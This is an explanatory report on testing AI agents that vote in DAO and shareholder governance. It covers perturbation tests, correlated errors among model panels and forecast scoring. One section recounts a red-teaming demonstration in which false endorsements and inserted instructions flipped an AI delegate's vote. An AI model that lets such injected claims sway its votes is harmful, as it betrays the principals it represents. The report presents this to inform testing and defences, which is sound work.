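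Some decisive edits should turn a bad proposal into a good one, such as cutting a $1.4 million request to $900,000. The assessor should also change some numbers without crossing a threshold. For example, raising the request from $900,000 to $950,000 should not change the vote, and an agent that switches to "no" is probably reacting to the increase instead of applying the rule.

*perturber* (2026) describes a tool that automatically makes harmless edits, such as adding double negatives or changing the reading level. These edits can be very small. In one example, repeating a few letters and question marks in "Which describes a chemical change?" made a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

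The procedure is simple:

1. Choose proposals on which independent reviewers agree about the right vote.
2. Run the agent on each unchanged proposal several times.
3. Make one edit at a time. If the budget changes, update it everywhere it appears, unless the test is about a mismatch.
4. Show reviewers the versions without saying which is the original, and ask how the agent should vote on each.
5. Run the agent on the edited versions as many times as on the originals, in random order and with a fresh memory each time.
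6. Compare how often the vote changes after an edit with how often it changes between unchanged runs.

### Measuring random variation first

Operators can reduce, but not eliminate, the variation between runs on the same proposal by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is similar to voting in that the model reads text and picks from a few options. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

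In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four more capable models ten times on identical material at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts in one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A DAO should expect the same instability in close decisions, so an agent that is consistent on routine grants may still be unreliable on contested ones. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

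Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, show how to separate this noise from the effect of an edit. They gave 25 models the same question twice, then a reworded version of its instructions twice. The effect of the rewording is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{same}}$$

where *A*<sub>same</sub> is how often a model agrees with itself on identical wording and *A*<sub>reworded</sub> is how often it agrees across the two wordings. Rewording cost an average of 5.7 percentage points of agreement when models judged whether a statement was true, and 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five.

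This subtraction can make an erratic model look robust. On the coherence task, Gemini Flash gave the same answer 98.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 68.8% after rewording, a loss of 29.8 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, but its answers already differed a third of the time on identical wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the result if a model's answers to identical wording match less than 90% of the time. A DAO could adopt the same rule and send such an agent back to its operator before testing any edits.

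### Two error rates

A perturbation test can go wrong in two ways, so it needs two error rates:

$$F = \frac{\text{harmless edits that change the vote}}{\text{all harmless edits}}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{decisive edits that do not change the vote}}{\text{all decisive edits}}$$

*F* is the false-change rate and *M* is the missed-change rate. Suppose an assessor picks 20 sound proposals that an agent approved. The assessor has the agent vote three more times on each unchanged proposal and once on each edited version, then compares each new vote with the original.

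| Version | Comparisons | Votes changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Different length | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Different author | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Budget breaks the reserve rule | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Payload pays too much | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Nine of the 60 harmless edits changed the vote, so *F* is 15%, about 10 points above the random variation. Paraphrasing the proposal or changing its length made no visible difference. The problem is the author's name, because changing it changed the vote in seven of 20 cases. Seven or more changes would be very unlikely if the true rate were 5%.

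The agent missed 14 of the 40 decisive edits, so *M* is 35%. It noticed nearly all the budget changes but missed 60% of the payload changes. The operator should look at how the agent receives and reads payloads, and the DAO should not let it vote on code upgrades in the meantime.

One possible repair comes from *Mind the Gap*, which describes a detector for proposals whose code does something different from their description. The detector has a language model find the words in the description that justify each action in the code, rather than asking it whether the two match overall. It found 98.3% of the mismatches on average, and 81.7% of its alarms were right.

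The example includes only proposals that the agent originally got right, because including others can make the rates misleading. If the agent had wrongly rejected the $900,000 grant and then correctly rejected the $1.4 million version, its unchanged vote would count as a miss. The assessor should report how many proposals this rule excluded, and count a switch to "abstain" separately.

The two rates should be reported separately. If they were combined into one score and most of the edits were harmless, an agent that always votes yes could score well without reading anything, as it could in a backtest. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that any score that treats the two rates symmetrically gives the same mark to a model that never changes its answer and one that changes it after every edit.

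Chen and colleagues measured both rates for seven models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, which judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the models wrongly changed their verdict after only 5.5% of harmless edits, but failed to change it after 68.1% of decisive ones. Even the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the decisive edits. A DAO that tested only paraphrases would therefore have overestimated how reliable these models were.

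The models detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". They also missed most edits that deleted a condition. In a DAO proposal, that condition might be "payments stop if the team misses a milestone", so the test should delete conditions as well as change numbers.

### Checking the edits themselves

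A failed test may be the assessor's fault, because an edit meant to preserve a sentence's meaning can change it. Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. For 67.4% of the first 46 edits, most reviewers thought the sentence's claim had changed. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but reviewers still disagreed so much about the lengthened sentences that the researchers left them out of the results.

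A DAO can lengthen a proposal without giving voters new reasons to support or oppose it by using only material already in the proposal. A voter could reasonably treat an added sentence such as "The community has discussed this plan at length" as a point in the plan's favour, even though it may look like padding.

A model may not change its verdict even when an edit should reverse it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged answers to health questions before and after such edits. It reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Ambiguous marking criteria or badly made edits may account for some of the failures, so human reviewers need to confirm the right vote for both versions of a proposal and should discard any edit they can't agree on.

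### Ballots that change with the question

An assessor can also change the ballot format. A person who prefers a park to a car park should do so whether the ballot asks for one choice, several approvals or a score for each option. *Generative AI voting* (2026), a study in *EPJ Data Science*, tested whether AI voters are this consistent. It also tested how well they predict real people's ballots and what happens when the ballots are counted together.

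Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras used survey data from three US national elections and from City Idea, a 2023 project in which residents of Aarau in Switzerland decided how to spend 50,000 francs. They had language models vote as each respondent, based on details such as age, politics and project preferences. The six models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, all now outdated. The study used only three of them for the US elections.

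The researchers compared each AI ballot with the person's real one by looking at pairs of options. For example, if the person preferred a football pitch to a herb garden, the researchers checked whether the AI ballot showed the same preference.

| Vote | Options | People represented | Match with individuals | Match from picking one option at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, 2012–2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% | 50% |
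| Aarau survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% | 20% |
| Aarau's actual vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% | 3% |

The last column is exact only for single-choice ballots, but it shows that much of the decline comes from having more options. The US elections were also easier to predict because the models knew each voter's ideology and party. Even so, a 5.7% match is very poor for an agent meant to represent somebody, and giving the models the person's stated project preferences wasn't enough to fix it.

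When the researchers changed the ballot format, GPT-4o mini's choices were 74.3% consistent and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 71.2%, compared with 97.1% for people. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had to vote again in each format. In Aarau's actual vote, people distributed points among projects, and the researchers derived their single choices and approvals from those points, so their ballots were bound to agree. The Aarau survey is a fairer test because people answered in each format.

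Changing the order of the projects usually made no difference, but Llama 3 8B chose two more projects on average when they were in their original order. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues had also found in *LLM Voting* that presentation order and voting method affected the choices of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

### Why the collective result was steadier

The group results were much closer to the human ones than the individual ballots were. In Aarau, the method used to choose the winners made a large difference. The simplest method, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project, then the next most popular one that fits the remaining budget, and so on. The "equal shares" method divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they supported.

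With 1,703 voters and 50,000 francs, each voter's share is about 29 francs. A 500-franc project can win if 18 supporters put in their full shares, while a 25,000-franc water playground needs 852. Many cheap projects can therefore win even if the AI misrepresents some of their supporters. Under the greedy method, a few misplaced votes can put an expensive project near the top, where it uses money that would have paid for several cheaper ones.

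Equal shares and a similar proportional method matched 69.9% of the human result on average, which was 31.6% higher than the greedy method. Part of this advantage came from choosing more winners, and it fell to 22.8% when Majumdar and colleagues compared the same number of winners. In a separate simulation in which 80% of voters did not vote, equal shares kept 84% of the original winners. This stability therefore comes partly from the counting rule and would help with many kinds of missing or faulty ballots.

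This is good news for a city that wants to include people who might not vote, for whom the researchers found AI representatives most useful. But it does not show that any one representative is reliable. Similarly, Ayyagari found in rankings of AI models that Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its individual verdicts between runs, but the models at the top stayed the same.

Large groups are more reliable because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. An agent that is also right 60% of the time would do little harm with one vote, but if 51 of those people delegate to it, it decides every vote and the DAO is right only 60% of the time.

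Most DAO proposals are also decided by a yes-or-no vote on a single question, so the method of equal shares cannot soften a mistake by funding several other projects. A DAO needs to test a powerful delegate's individual votes and cannot rely on evidence that thousands of AI ballots produce a sensible total.

### Hall's agent and the false endorsements

In January 2026, JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis, the two firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes. JPMorgan would rely on an internal system instead, according to *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026). Andrew Hall built an AI version himself and describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*.

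Hall began with a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. He and the model wrote a statement of his views on corporate governance, including his support for transparency and his scepticism about concentrated power. He then deliberately gave the agent a difficult case, a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the same reasons he would have given.

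Hall then added a false claim that major investors and both advisory firms supported the proposal, along with an instruction on how to vote. The agent switched to "yes", although what Microsoft would have to do had not changed. Hall says that advanced models often recognise this kind of attack and object to it, but this one didn't.

His next agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, was the replica of ISS that agreed with the firm on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. He based its instructions on ISS's principles, but small changes to them, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably affected the agreement rate. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore influence many votes at once. An assessor should reword the agent's instructions as well as the proposals, and treat any wording that changes many votes as a policy decision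 for the principal.

The replica was harder to manipulate than a model without the ISS instructions, which several kinds of reframing had swayed. Hall still changed the replica's vote on a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed the proposal. The replica had too, and its stated reason was that the proposal interfered too much in running the company. After Hall added a section claiming that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that large asset managers supported it, the replica voted yes.

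These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such an attack would work. Hall doesn't report running the original proposals repeatedly, so some of the changed votes could in principle have been random. The text he gave his personal agent also combined false endorsements with an instruction, so it is unclear which changed the vote. A proper perturbation test would try each separately on many proposals and also count the attempts that failed. But Hall says he found a way to change his agent's vote in only about ten minutes, and he isn't a hacker. A proposal's author with millions of dollars at stake could try for much longer.

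The evidence that endorsements alone can affect models is stronger. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 small and medium-sized models exam questions in maths, law and medicine, adding a line that named someone who favoured a particular answer but gave no argument for it. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. A first-year medical student's support for a wrong answer reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, while a board-certified physician's reduced it by 35.6.

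The physician's support for the right answer raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so deferring to an expert can help if the expert is real and knows the answer. But a proposal's author can falsely claim anyone's support. Hall suggests instructing agents to focus on what a proposal would do and discount claims about who supports it. A DAO could go further and let an agent consider an endorsement only after a tool has confirmed it with the endorser. The assessor could then add genuine and false endorsements to the same proposal and check that the false ones have no effect.

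Gudiño-Rosero, Contet and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that inserted text can also distort models' summaries of public opinion, especially where opinion is closely divided.

Hall also wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in wording would alter a recommendation. The operator of a DAO's agent could check for this in every live vote by also running the agent on two or three paraphrases of the proposal. If the votes differ, the agent should alert a person instead of voting. Hall recommends treating an AI agent as one adviser among several, and says he won't let his own agent vote unsupervised again any time soon.

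### What a pass leaves open

Passing a perturbation test shows that an agent's votes changed when they should have, and only then, on the edits the assessor tried. The agent may still have poor judgement. For example, an agent might approve every grant that leaves at least $8 million in the treasury. It would ignore paraphrases and authors' names and respond correctly to every budget edit, but it would also approve a $900,000 grant for software that nobody needs. The test would reveal this flaw only if one of the edits changed how useful the software was.

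Some qualities of a proposal are hard to change with a single edit. An assessor can alter a price in seconds, but making a team less trustworthy may mean rewriting its whole history, and reviewers may disagree about whether the new version should be rejected. A test made up of easy edits will therefore focus too much on numbers at the expense of judgments about people.

The operator may also adjust the agent to handle familiar edits, so this test needs to be as secret and fresh as the exam. But the assessor can only write edits for flaws that somebody has thought of. An assessor who missed the bug in Compound's Proposal 62, as the voters did, would not have tested for it.

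## What agreement among several models shows

One model may notice a flaw that another misses, so a DAO might put a proposal to several models and trust them when they agree. In *Cybergov V0*, Karim argues that three independent models should do better together than alone if each reaches a sound judgement more than half the time. The reasoning is correct, but language models are often far from independent.

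### Condorcet's jury theorem

Karim's argument is a version of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Voters' errors are independent if one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. If errors are independent and each voter is right more than half the time, larger groups are more reliable, and a large enough group is almost always right.

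For three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three models make independent errors and each is right on 70% of proposals, their majority vote is right on 78.4%. But if each is right on only 40% of a hard class of proposals, the majority vote is right on 35.2% of them, which is worse than using a single model.

A good overall score can hide a class like this. Suppose each model is right on 85% of the easier two thirds of proposals and 40% of the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority of three would be right about 74% of the time. A very large panel would get nearly all the easier proposals right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it would score about 67%, lower than a single model's 70%.

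*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two conditions are in fundamental tension, and this example shows how that tension can arise. Across all proposals, the models are right more often than not, but they tend to fail together on the hard ones. Within the hard proposals, their errors may be independent, but the models are usually wrong.

Models can also fail together because they share training data or methods. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, effectively share one judgement on 60% of proposals, and judge the rest independently. The majority is then right on 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4%, or about 73.4%, of proposals. That is 3.4 percentage points better than a single model, compared with 8.4 points if the models judged every proposal independently.

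### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

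Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, and so did more accurate models. In the first set, accuracy mattered far more. The researchers' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. In the second set, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy.

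Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, compared each only with similarly capable ones from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

In a yes-or-no vote, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so a DAO mainly needs to know how often their errors fall on the same proposals. Researchers often measure this as a correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation *ρ* among *n* models into an effective number of independent votes:

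$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was correct 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. Kohli found that the difficulty of the questions, some of which had also divided people, explained only 7% to 14% of this shortfall.

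Newer models share mistakes too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. That is about 2.5 times as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so it is better to count shared failures directly.

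Choosing models from different developers may do little to stop them accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

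Their formula for joint errors helps to explain this. If two models approve fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of unsound proposals, the fraction that both approve is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each approve 20% of unsound proposals. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 4%, within the 5% limit in the collateral specification. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both approve 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A DAO may therefore gain more from more accurate models than from more varied ones.

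Human delegates may be more independent of one another than AI agents are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions. But a DAO that replaces ten human delegates with ten AI agents could lose a lot of independent judgement, even if each agent is as accurate as the person it replaces.

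### When every model reads the same evidence

Models with nothing else in common will still make the same mistake if they all receive the same bad data. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes depend on the evidence they see, not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. If the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases, even a huge jury that always interprets it correctly will be right only 90% of the time.

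*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives an example from a similar task. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered 1,189 questions about whether an event had happened, using the same search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He had, but none of the ten sources mentioned him as a host, so all three models answered no.

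The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so their votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. The majority was right 82.9% of the time, but would have been right about 91% of the time if the errors had been independent.

A DAO could easily have the same problem. Three models that received the false figure of $48 million in stablecoins from the earlier example would probably all approve the grant. A shared summary is also risky. In Cybergov, one model helps to prepare the text that all three voters read, so if that model leaves out a condition on payments, none of the voters will see it. At least one model should therefore get the original proposal and payload, with treasury figures from a separate source.

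Some evidence suggests that varying the inputs helps. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three set-ups to classify speakers at council meetings, giving each set-up different examples or context. Individually, the set-ups were right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time, and the majority answer was right 87.7% of the time.

### Different roles for the same model

Giving models different roles takes less work than finding different evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, then had them judge whether the same evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic was more useful, since its errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the advocate's.

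Ji also tried seven rewrites of the instructions. On 120 new questions, the panel got 49 wrong under the original instructions and under every rewrite. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) similarly concludes that giving copies of a model different strategies for maths problems does not produce the expected gain.

Assigning models different roles can still help them detect different risks, but a simple majority vote may lose that benefit. If only Cybergov's security-focused model detects a dangerous permission in a payload, the other two can outvote it. A safer rule would send any specific security objection to human review, however the other models vote.

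### What a panel can improve

Repeated voting reduces random variation. If an agent gives its usual answer in 80% of runs, the majority of five runs will match that answer about 94% of the time. But the usual answer may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from an experiment in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. Even when at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

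Using different models makes errors somewhat less correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 across families. Panels with less correlated errors tended to improve more on the performance of their best member.

However, many panels do not beat their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%. The table compares panels with their best members.

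| Study | Panel | Majority right | Best member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | 3 models | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Kohli, first set of questions | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third set | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | 3 set-ups of one model | 87.7% | 86.7% |

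The last column favours single models because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. A DAO that doesn't know which model is best can use a panel to avoid relying on a bad one. Once the DAO has a good exam, it may do better to have the top model vote and the others look for objections.

### Disagreement as a reason for human review

A narrow majority is weak evidence, even from independent models. If each is right with probability *p*, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that a majority with a lead of *m* votes is right are

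$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

If three models are each right 70% of the time, a 3–0 vote is right about 93% of the time. A 2–1 vote is right 70% of the time, no better than asking one model. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that an 8–6 split among 14 such advisers would be right 84.5% of the time.

In Kota's experiment, the majority answer was right 88.3% of the time when the models were unanimous, but only 57.8% of the time when they split. The models probably split mostly on hard questions. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the models were unanimous in more than half of the cases where the majority was wrong. Kota also recorded the models' stated confidence, which helped to find many of these unanimous errors. The counts below follow from Kota's accuracy figures.

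| What a person reviews | Questions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split votes | 211 (18%) | 89 | 114 |
| Split votes, and unanimous votes with low average confidence | 626 (53%) | 191 | 12 |

The second rule finds far more errors, but people would have to review over half the questions. Kota also set the confidence cut-off using the same questions, so a DAO should test its own cut-off on new ones.

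Too little disagreement can also be a sign that models aren't independent. Three independent models that are each right 82% of the time should disagree on 44% of questions (1 − 0.82³ − 0.18³), but Kota's models disagreed on only 18%. Sasahara and colleagues note that easy questions or differences in accuracy can also cause such a shortfall, so it doesn't prove that the models depend on each other.

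Having the models debate until they agree is unlikely to be a good substitute for human review. Kota's debating panel was right only 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes the drop in accuracy to confident models persuading others to adopt their mistakes, but only 88 individual answers changed during the debate, with a net loss of two correct ones. Most of the drop must have had another cause, perhaps the different prompts. Still, the debate brought little benefit. A DAO that allows debate should record each model's vote beforehand so that the original disagreement remains visible.

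A person reviewing a split vote may find that one model missed a fact, or that the proposal is ambiguous and its author needs to clarify it. The models may also agree on the facts but weigh growth and safety differently, in which case the principal's preferences should decide the vote.

### Choosing and using a panel

1. Give each candidate model the same exam separately, and record every answer. People should check the answer key, because Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate less accurate models that share their mistakes.
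2. For each class of proposal, count the unsound proposals that every member of a possible panel approves. The overlap can vary by task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 to 0.50.
3. Among models that are accurate enough, prefer those with the fewest joint misses.
4. Test the chosen panel on new proposals. Two of Ji's sets of instructions scored the same on 24 practice questions but differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 new ones.
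5. Decide in advance which disagreements will go to a person, and leave enough time for the review before voting closes.
6. Have a person check a random sample of unanimous votes too.

Suppose an exam contains 60 unsound proposals, and the DAO wants a second model to check model A.

| Pair | Missed by A | Missed by the other | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2.4 |
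| A and C | 12 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Although B is more accurate than C, pairing A with C catches more unsound proposals. If any objection leads to a review, A and B together miss ten unsound proposals, while A and C miss only four. The DAO should also count false alarms, since two models that each object to a different 10% of sound proposals would send 20% of them for review.

Once the panel is in use, Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. The operator asks each model, in separate runs, whether a grant would leave at least $8 million in the treasury and whether it would leave less than $8 million. If two models answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same error, because only one of those answers can be right. The check misses shared errors when both models get both answers wrong, because their answers are still consistent.

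## Scoring forecasts and results over time

Several models can agree on a proposal and all be wrong, and the DAO may not find out until it has spent the money. An agent's record over months of live votes can show how good its judgement is, but only if it made checkable predictions that nobody can rewrite afterwards.

### Committing to forecasts before the vote

A yes or no vote gives an assessor little to score. Before each vote, for example on a grant to build a savings app, the agent should also give probabilities for specific consequences.

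| If the DAO approves the grant | Agent's probability | How the assessor will check |
|---|---|---|
| Will the app work by March 31? | 80% | Install and use it on April 1 |
| Will at least 500 accounts use it in June? | 55% | Count them on the blockchain on July 1 |
| Will the team ask for more money before July? | 30% | Search the forum on July 1 |

The assessor should write the questions, because an agent that chose its own could pick near-certainties, such as whether the team will post an update. Someone other than the team should also supply the answers, because the team has an interest in declaring its milestones met.

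*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to lock in such forecasts on a blockchain. The agent publishes a hash of its probabilities combined with a random string before the deadline, then reveals the probabilities and the string afterwards, as an assessor can do with a secret list of test proposals. This prevents other agents from copying the forecasts before the deadline and the agent from changing them after it.

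The system is designed to add each agent's results to the ERC-8004 reputation registry, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say prevents selective reporting. But an operator could still register 20 agents and advertise only the best one. Even if none of the 20 had any skill, there would be about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would pass a test that unskilled agents pass 5% of the time. A DAO should make operators name the agent they want assessed before its first forecast, and count any forecast they fail to reveal as completely wrong.

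### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the agent gave to event *i*, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

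Suppose an agent gives each of ten teams an 80% chance of meeting its milestone, and six of them do. Each success contributes (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each failure contributes 0.8², or 0.64. The agent's score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28. A 60% forecast for every team would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the agent did worse than a fixed forecast that can be made without reading the applications.

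The 60% rule relies on hindsight, so the success rate of earlier grants would be a fairer baseline. If that rate had been 70%, the baseline would have scored 0.25 and still beaten the agent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also uses base rates to judge models on 3,000 questions from the betting website Polymarket, because a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much a model learned from each question.

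An agent can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating. If an event's true probability is *q* and the agent says *p*, its expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the agent does best by making *p* equal to *q*.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Events that a well-calibrated agent gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The agent in the example looks overconfident, but ten milestones are too few to be sure. Even if every team had an 80% chance of success, six or fewer of the ten would succeed about 12% of the time.

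Good calibration isn't enough either. An agent that gives all ten teams a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated in this example, but its forecasts don't help the DAO choose between them. Suppose another agent gives five teams an 80% chance and the other five a 40% chance, and four of the first group and two of the second succeed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard formula that shows why this agent is better. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus the "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures.

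| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten teams | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten teams | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The DAO's gains come from resolution. If each grant costs $60,000 and produces $100,000 of benefits when the team succeeds, the DAO would break even by funding all ten teams and gain $100,000 by funding only the five that the last agent preferred.

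Calibration is easier to correct. If an agent's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, the operator can convert future ones to 60%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that a statistical adjustment of this kind improved AI forecasters' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The operator has to set the adjustment before the next round of forecasts, because fitting it to the outcomes of those forecasts would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

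### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on public questions about news, politics and economics. Metaculus runs competitions between AI forecasters and a team of professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

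| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a DAO can't assume that any given agent is as good as the best ones. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about AI forecasters, which he had written a year earlier couldn't compete with the best people. In August 2026, AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

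The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. On its benchmark, the institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from 2024 and from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

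The more important objection for a DAO is that some models may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the prices they received, and that none beat those prices after correction for the number of tests. Most DAO proposals have no market price to copy, so an agent that forecasts elections well may do much worse on a grant to an obscure software team.

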